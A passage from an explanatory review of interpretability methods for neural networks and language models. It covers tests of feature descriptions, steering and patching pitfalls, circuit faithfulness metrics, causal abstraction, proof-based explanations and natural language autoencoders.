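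The line did worse than a coin flip partly because it used activations only at the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. The gradient is accurate only for fairly small edits. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's highest observed activation, most of the gradient's estimates were off by more than half.

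Guo and colleagues also prove that observation alone cannot solve this problem in general. Ordinary prompts show how the output changes as activations vary within their natural range. An edit along a single feature's direction usually moves the activation outside that range, and two networks that behave identically within it can respond to the edit in opposite ways. A researcher who has the weights can calculate the gradient, then make the edit to check it.

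Scores for descriptions have the same weakness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Paulo and colleagues that several scores based on activating texts correlated negatively with a score based on interventions. The problem also affects model steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose which ones to steer with.

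### Describing a feature by its outputs

If descriptions of inputs do not predict effects, researchers can describe the effects directly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to do this that require little computation. In vocabulary projection, they multiply the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's final activations into a score for each token. This gives a list of the tokens that the feature would promote if no later layer changed its effect. In TokenChange, they strengthen the feature on 32 random prompts and list the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a description from the list.

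One study tested descriptions on inputs and outputs separately. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For outputs, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts, 57% with vocabulary projection and 55% with TokenChange.

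The usual descriptions did better on the input test, and descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best overall. Two descriptions of the same feature can pass both tests and still give a reader different ideas of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 features where both had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases, covered different aspects that made sense together in 23, and had no clear connection in 13. In the other 23, the output description was more general.

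These figures probably overstate how precise the descriptions are, since the judge only had to distinguish a feature from two random ones. A description as loose as "conflict" might be enough to identify the war feature. Descriptions built from lists of tokens work for features that promote particular words, but may miss features that track something like position in a sentence.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that few features are closely tied to both input and output words. They used vocabulary projection to list 20 tokens for each feature. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on the list. Its output score measures how much strengthening the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of a token on the list. In Gemma 2, features in early layers tended to have high input scores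 and output scores near zero, while features in late layers tended to show the reverse. Features in middle layers tended to score low on both.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it a lot, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair. The "primary" feature's label describes the word the model has just read, but someone who steers with the feature would probably expect the label to describe the word the model will write.

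Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and reported two to three times better steering on a standard benchmark, compared with another study's results for SAEs. In their own runs, the improvement was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, so the higher average shows that the output score can identify good features, but not that every concept has one.

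### When a patch opens a route the network does not use

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. It has three hidden values, h₁, h₂ and h₃:

```
hidden values for input x:   (x, 0, x)
output:                      0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

run on 1                          (1, 0, 1)    output 1
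run on 5                          (5, 0, 5)    output 5

patch from 5 into 1:
  along h₃                        (1, 0, 5)    output 5
  along h₁                        (5, 0, 1)    output 1
  along h₂                        (1, 0, 1)    output 1
  halfway between h₁ and h₂       (3, 2, 1)    output 5
```

The network passes its input to the output through h₃. It ignores h₁, and h₂ is zero for every input. But a patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output from 1 to 5. The value along this direction differs between the two inputs because h₁ differs, and the patch writes part of that difference into h₂, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ dormant because it could change the output but never does on ordinary inputs.

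They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that one layer of neurons contributed little to this task. They searched that layer for the direction that, when patched, would most make the model prefer the other name. For comparison, they ran the same search at a point in the residual stream that information about the order of the names has to pass through. They then removed the part of each direction that the next step of the network ignores, as the toy network ignores h₁, and patched again.

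| What they patched | How much of the right name's lead it removed |
|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% |
| The best direction in that layer | 47% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 14% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 141% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 128% |

A value above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The first two rows are the clearest warning, because copying one direction had a large effect, but copying the whole layer, which includes that direction, had almost none. Removing the ignored part, which cannot influence the answer by itself, also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed this check.

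Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks really spread information over many neurons. They also show that the check can reject a good explanation. In the toy network, h₃ is the direction that really carries the signal. When they remove the ignored part of h₃ and patch along what remains, the output changes from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

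That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the direction between h₁ and h₂. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃ does. So the check cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden values can swap the two directions. They argue that in a real network such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model.

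Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the direction in the layer of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They routinely see much higher rates in other work, around 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model share this task, so a part that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Whatever the effect is called, the first two rows of the table show that a successful patch along one direction does not establish that the layer normally performs the task.

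### When an ablation changes nothing

Conversely, a network may use a feature even if removing it has little effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated a language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, one at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

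Suppose a layer adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later layer adds 2 points only when the first contribution is missing. Ablating the first layer lowers the score by only 1 point, which understates its normal contribution by two thirds. Researchers can detect this by measuring how later layers change after the ablation, or by holding those layers at their original values. A network may also store the same information twice, so that removing either copy alone does little and researchers have to remove both.

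### Steering that works only on average

Steering a feature can have the predicted effect on average and the opposite effect on many inputs. If it raises a score by 2 on eight prompts and lowers it by 3 on two others, the average change is +1, and the two failures can't be seen from that average.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this for directions built from pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. Each direction is the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers. Braun tested such directions for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Tan and colleagues had already found that steering this model worked well for some sets but not for others, and that the effect on individual questions could be negligible or the opposite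 of the intended one.

Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the average direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Researchers can measure both properties before steering, which gives them early warning that it may be unreliable.

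Braun also built directions for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt. The directions differed but worked about equally well, so steering successfully with one can't show that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour.

### What to predict before an intervention

Changing a feature is a fair test of its description only if someone works out what the description predicts before seeing the results. They should state which inputs and tokens the edit will affect, which outputs will change and to what, and what will stay the same. The prediction about what will stay the same is often the most important. The supposed coffee feature in Llama passed a steering test, and only its effect on a sentence about a funeral showed that the label was wrong.

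The result of an edit also needs comparisons. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes a run in which activations pass through the SAE with no feature changed, so that errors in the SAE's copy do not count as effects of the edit. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) applies the same edits to randomly chosen features that are active on the test inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend edits of matched size, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of outputs that should not change. Together with checks for the problems above, this gives the following controls:

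| Control | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Pass activations through the SAE without an edit | Blaming the feature for the SAE's errors |
| Make an edit of the same size to random active features | Mistaking general disruption for a specific effect |
| Use a value recorded on a real input | Relying on an activation that never occurs naturally |
| Measure unrelated outputs | Missing side effects |
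| Patch the whole layer as well as one direction | Using a dormant route |
| Hold later layers at their original values | Missing a feature because other parts compensate |
| Report results for each input | Hiding reversals in an average |

Even with these controls, it helps to choose an edit for which rival descriptions predict different results. The swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" fits the label "California", but it would also fit features that only make the word "Sacramento" more likely. To test which description is right, researchers could ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and again replace the Texas features with these. If the features represent California, Claude should answer "Los Angeles".

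## Can an explanation of a whole computation be shown to be the right one?

Researchers can test a claim about a feature by changing that feature, but the network's answer usually depends on many parts working together. To explain the answer, they have to say which parts matter and what each one passes on to the next. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour.

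One of the best-known circuits is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each of the model's 12 attention layers has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each step, they replaced the signal from a head to a later part of the model with the signal it sends when the sentence contains other names, and looked for the heads where this changed the answer most.

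They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, which do the task in three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on where.
2. Other heads use this to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. "Name mover" heads copy the name that still gets attention, "Mary", to the output.

The circuit also includes eight backup heads, which take over when the name movers stop working. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

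### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. To run the circuit by itself, they replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. They then set three conditions for a good circuit:

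```
M: the whole model     C: the circuit
K: any set of heads in C     v: one head in C
F(X): average lead of the right name when only X works normally
X \ K: X with the heads in K disabled

faithfulness    |F(M) − F(C)| is small
completeness    |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every K
minimality      every v has some K, not containing v, for which
                disabling v as well as K changes F(C \ K) a lot
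```

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in most of the literature on explanations, because it compares only outputs. The whole model's average lead was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, which is 87% of the whole model's lead.

Completeness matters because a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two copies of a circuit, and either copy can produce the answer. If researchers find only one copy, their circuit is perfectly faithful. But if they disable that copy, nothing is left of their circuit, and the model still answers correctly. Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including heads that do nothing.

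The 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some only barely, with an effect of about 1% of the model's lead. The completeness results were mixed. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every set of heads, so they tried random sets and whole groups of similar heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the worst cases by adding heads to K one at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's lead. The model must therefore have ways of finding the right name that are not in the circuit.

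A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score, differed from the model by only 0.1. It was more faithful than the full circuit, but disabling random sets of heads showed that it was less complete.

Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict how the model would handle new sentences. If the model avoids the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition.

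### What the 87% depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the same circuit gets very different scores depending on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and other mechanisms in language models and found that no two had used the same method. They then varied the method for GPT-2 small:

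| Choice | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Disable connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Disable heads at every token, including those where the circuit uses them | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

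Disabling a head changes what it sends to every later part of the model, while disabling a connection affects only one of those parts. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, so disabling every connection outside that set is arguably the best test of their claim. Under that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

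The choice in the last row can change a circuit's score. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. Both have an average lead of 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% when the averages are compared. But its scores on the two sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Individual scores also varied widely in the real data, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average even if it differs from the model on many sentences.

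Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change what is being measured. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with other names keeps the information that some name should come next, so the test measures how the model chooses between names. Setting activations to zero removes that information as well, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model write a name. Both tests are valid, but a score of 87% means little unless researchers say what it measures.

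### Testing what each part passes on

A circuit specifies which parts matter. Researchers who also claim to know what information each part passes on can test that claim by swapping activations that it implies are interchangeable. For example, Wang and colleagues claimed that certain heads pass on the position of the earlier "John" and not the name. The model's lead hardly changed when they swapped in those heads' outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, but it fell sharply when they changed the position.

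In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this idea into a general method called causal scrubbing. Researchers state what each part of the network is supposed to compute. They replace each part's activation with one from a randomly chosen input for which the explanation gives the same value. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. In its strict form, the method treats every route from input to output separately. As Miller and colleagues point out, the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical.

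Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm and asks whether the network carries it out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the example of a network that receives four objects and must say whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. One possible algorithm works out each comparison separately:

```
left   = (a equals b)
right  = (c equals d)
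output = (left equals right)

                                    left    right    output
base input:    a ≠ b,  c = d        no      yes      no
source input:  a = b,  c ≠ d        yes     no       no
base, with left from the source     yes     yes      yes
```

The last row shows an interchange intervention. The algorithm answers "no" to both inputs, but it answers "yes" when it processes the base input with the value of `left` from the source. If the network computes `left` somewhere, copying the corresponding activation from the source run to the base run should also produce a "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

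To make the swap, researchers need a map that locates `left` in the network's activations. They usually train this map, because the value may be spread over many neurons. The map converts an activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for `left`. The researchers swap those numbers, then apply the map in reverse to get an activation that the network can process.

### How many explanations can pass?

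Statisticians call the parameters of a model identifiable if different values always lead to different observable data. If someone knows only that two numbers multiply to 12, the numbers are not identifiable, because 3 and 4 fit as well as 2 and 6. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests.

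They checked this with networks small enough to search almost completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including these two:

| a | b | a or b | not both | a but not b | b but not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
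| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR is 1 when "a or b" and "not both" are both 1 or, equivalently, when either "a but not b" or "b but not a" is 1. An explanation of how the network computes XOR should therefore identify which intermediate values it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tested every subset of the network that connected the inputs to the output, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that fitted each circuit's activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

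Several interpretations can fit one neuron's activations perfectly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when its inputs, a and b, are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count activations above 0.25 as "on", and "a and b" if we count only those above 0.75.

Starting from algorithms did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for computing XOR against the same network. Both achieved perfect accuracy, and together they could be matched to the network's neurons in 159 ways.

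Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

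These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one only adds a harmless connection to the other. But two different algorithms passed the same strict test on the same network, and removing near-duplicates would not change that. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also question whether a small difference in size is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

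In their paper on dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues argue that this explains much of the field's unreliability. When several explanations fit equally well, small choices of method determine which one a researcher finds, and the explanations may predict different results on new inputs. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest why this happens in practice. If a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the answer, researchers can find one that is sufficient without finding the one the network normally uses.

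### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result about causal abstraction. Under a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, if researchers may use any map, however complicated. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

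The example with four objects shows why. Suppose the map rewrites an activation as the value of `left` and other numbers that identify the base input. After the swap, the map must turn these back into an activation. An unrestricted map can look up the algorithm's answer for the base input and the new value of `left`, then choose an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The swap then succeeds even if the network never compares the first two objects, because the map has done the comparison.

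The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In the task with four objects, simple linear maps worked less well in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the separate comparisons happen earlier. More flexible maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, and their accuracy exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

They then tried a version of the task with Mary and John on Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. But for one algorithm, which only copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the flexible maps were still too small.

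### Can stricter tests pick out the right explanation?

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. With linear maps, the alignment in the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant values linearly. If they don't, a linear test might reject the right explanation. The results can't justify the assumption, because the method depends on it. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend linear maps only to researchers who have other reasons to expect linear storage.

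Testing on new inputs also helps, if they differ enough from the training data. The flexible maps worked on sentences outside the training set. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule for finding the repeated one. An explanation that passes such a test is more credible, though two different explanations might both pass.

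Researchers can also check their methods on networks whose program they know. Tracr turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. One such program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". Miller and colleagues found that even here, the right circuit depends on the test. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the position information and makes it seem essential.

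An earlier study had counted that connection as part of the true circuit, but the three automatic methods it tested used replacement from other inputs, and they appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to test individual connections and compared their results with the circuit that replacement requires. All three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, is meant to narrow this gap with small transformers trained to carry out known programs. The training used interchange interventions, so the program is "known" in the sense that those interventions support it. A method that fails on these networks is hard to trust anywhere, though one that passes may still fail on a language model.

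### Two explanations of a network that combines shuffles

Researchers have already had a dispute of this kind about networks trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and they call combining two of its members multiplication. Several research teams trained the same type of small network to take any two of the 120 shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect.

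Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and each shuffle *a* can be assigned a matrix R(*a*) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. In the simplest case, the matrix is a single number, 1 for an even shuffle and −1 for an odd one. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

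```
1. look up the matrices of the two shuffles       R(a), R(b)
2. multiply them                                  R(a) R(b) = R(ab)
3. score each possible answer c                   trace of R(ab) R(c⁻¹)
```

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's main diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, and the trace is as large as it can be. The trigonometric method for clock arithmetic is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

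Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. In the network they studied most closely, two sets of matrices accounted for almost all of the variation in the numbers representing the input shuffles. The scores predicted by the algorithm explained 85% of the variation in the network's outputs. The researchers could also extract R(ab) from the hidden layer almost exactly. When they removed the larger of the two R(ab) matrices from the activations, the loss rose from nearly zero to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from guessing.

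Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and could find no sign of matrix multiplication, except for even and odd shuffles. They noticed instead that a typical neuron distinguished only a few kinds of shuffle. Their explanation is easiest to see for a neuron that helps to determine whether card 1 ends up in place 5. Each of the two shuffles makes a contribution, and the neuron adds them:

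```
place where the first shuffle puts card 1       1    2    3    4    5
contribution                                    4    2    0   −2   −4

place from which the second shuffle
moves a card to place 5                         1    2    3    4    5
contribution                                   −4   −2    0    2    4
```

If the first shuffle puts card 1 in place 2, and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the contributions are 2 and −2. They add up to zero, which happens exactly when card 1 ends up in place 5. The ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. With enough neurons for different cards and places, the network can work out the whole shuffle. The set of all shuffles that put card 1 in the same place is an example of a coset.

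Stander and colleagues tested this by altering 128 trained networks:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the numbers used for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one shuffle's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

All of this fits the explanation. Contributions that cancel out still cancel if both signs change, but not if only one does. The absolute value keeps the information that the ReLU discards, and it made the networks' loss even lower. Stander and colleagues say the matrix explanation does not predict this lower loss.

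They also argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. For the larger set of matrices, the trace in step 3 equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. So a network that checks card by card whether ab and c agree will tend to produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can compare such explanations by what each allows them to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write programs that read a network's weights and calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The most obvious program runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time and requires no understanding of the network. A program that uses an explanation can do less computation, but it must assume the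 worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A good explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof without lowering the guarantee much.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. The table gives the average guarantee for three of their 102 types of proof.

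| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's workings | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's division into three separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | More of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof in the table gives a much weaker guarantee. In these experiments, using more of the explanation made proofs shorter but also weakened the guarantee, because the explanation did not match the network exactly. More faithful explanations weakened it less. The fairest way to compare two explanations is therefore by the guarantees they give for proofs of similar length.

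*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together and works for mechanistic explanations from any source. However, it may be hard to use on large models. Networks deviate from any tidy explanation in many small ways that look like noise. These deviations mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must cover the worst case, in which they add up, and after several steps the guarantee can fall to zero.

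### What the proofs revealed about the shuffles

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to re-examine the two explanations of shuffling. They concluded that both described individual neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLU could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why the networks learned contributions that cancel out only in the right cases, or how the output weights use the results.

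Wu and colleagues found a pattern that connects the two. The larger set of matrices moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space onto one another, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, and a complete set of 25 neurons covers every pair. Any such neuron automatically has both properties that the earlier teams noticed.

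The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, who had found that networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the set learned more often needs only 25 neurons, while the other needs 100 because its matrices move at least ten points around.

To get a guarantee, their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong score in that version, and the most that the real network's differences from it could reduce this lead. If the lead is larger than this maximum reduction, the real network must be right. Symmetry makes the lead the same for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles in the idealised network, so the program has to run that network only once.

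| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy for 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not given |
| New explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% did not fit their explanation, for instance because some of the 25 pairs were missing. All of these networks had both of the properties that the earlier teams had described, so nobody had noticed the difference until the proofs failed.

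Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as in the original experiments. The original experiments could have refuted the explanation, but their results were only weak evidence for it.

A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation, for example, contains true observations, and a cleverer proof might get a better guarantee from it. A successful proof does not show that an explanation is the only one, since another might lead to an equally short proof and an equally good guarantee. But it does rule out that the explanation passed by luck on a convenient sample, because the guarantee covers every input.

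### When the explanation describes a stand-in

The idealised network in these proofs is a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers study in place of the original. Surrogates are common in interpretability. Examples include a circuit with the rest of the network set to average values, and the replacement model that Anthropic's researchers used to trace how Claude names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating all explanations as surrogates and judging them by how well people can use them to answer a stated range of questions about what the original would do, including after an intervention.

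An explanation of a surrogate applies to the original only as far as the two agree. Suppose a surrogate matches the original on 95% of inputs, and an explanation correctly predicts the surrogate on 90%. The explanation could then be wrong about the original on up to 15% of inputs. The errors may also be concentrated where they matter most. If 5% of inputs are attempts to get harmful advice, a surrogate could be wrong about every one of them and still match the original on 95% of inputs.

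Two programs can add up the same numbers by different methods, so matching outputs are also not enough to confirm an explanation of a network's steps. To find out whether the steps match, researchers have to make the same change in the surrogate and the original and compare the results, as Anthropic's researchers did when they edited Claude. Wu and colleagues went further and calculated the largest possible difference between their surrogate's outputs and the real network's. This was possible only because the network was tiny and its task had a known right answer for every input.

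## Can a network's activations be translated into text that we can trust?

Tracing a circuit, or proving how well a network performs, takes a lot of work for each behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), from a team at Anthropic, describes a much quicker way to get an explanation in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs of English about it. These explanations usually get the subject roughly right, and they have helped researchers find real problems in Claude. But many of their specific claims are false, and the score used to train NLAs does not measure whether the explanations are true.

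### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations researchers want to read. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation:

```
h  →  verbalizer  →  text  →  reconstructor  →  ĥ

h: an activation from one layer of the target model
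ĥ: the reconstruction of h from the text alone
```

The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of the list of numbers that normally represents one special token. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one h came from. It reads the description, and a simple learned function turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into ĥ.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token, so the researchers began training with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model reading each passage must be thinking about. Claude received only the passage, so its answers were in effect summaries. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor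 learned the reverse.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that gave a small reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild h from the new texts. This objective doesn't require the texts to be true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the texts turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

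A penalty helps prevent this by growing as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld explain that the warm start and this penalty keep the texts in fluent English, which the reconstruction error alone would not do.

Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

```
             average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
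FVE  =  1 −  ────────────────────        h̄: the average activation
             average of ‖h − h̄‖²
```

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

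### What the texts helped researchers find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rhyming couplet in which an earlier Claude model had seemed to plan the word "rabbit" before starting the second line. In Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's text for the line break also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break.

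The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the other lines were garbled. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. So the text pointed to something that affects the rhyme, but the reconstruction was a poor substitute for the activation.

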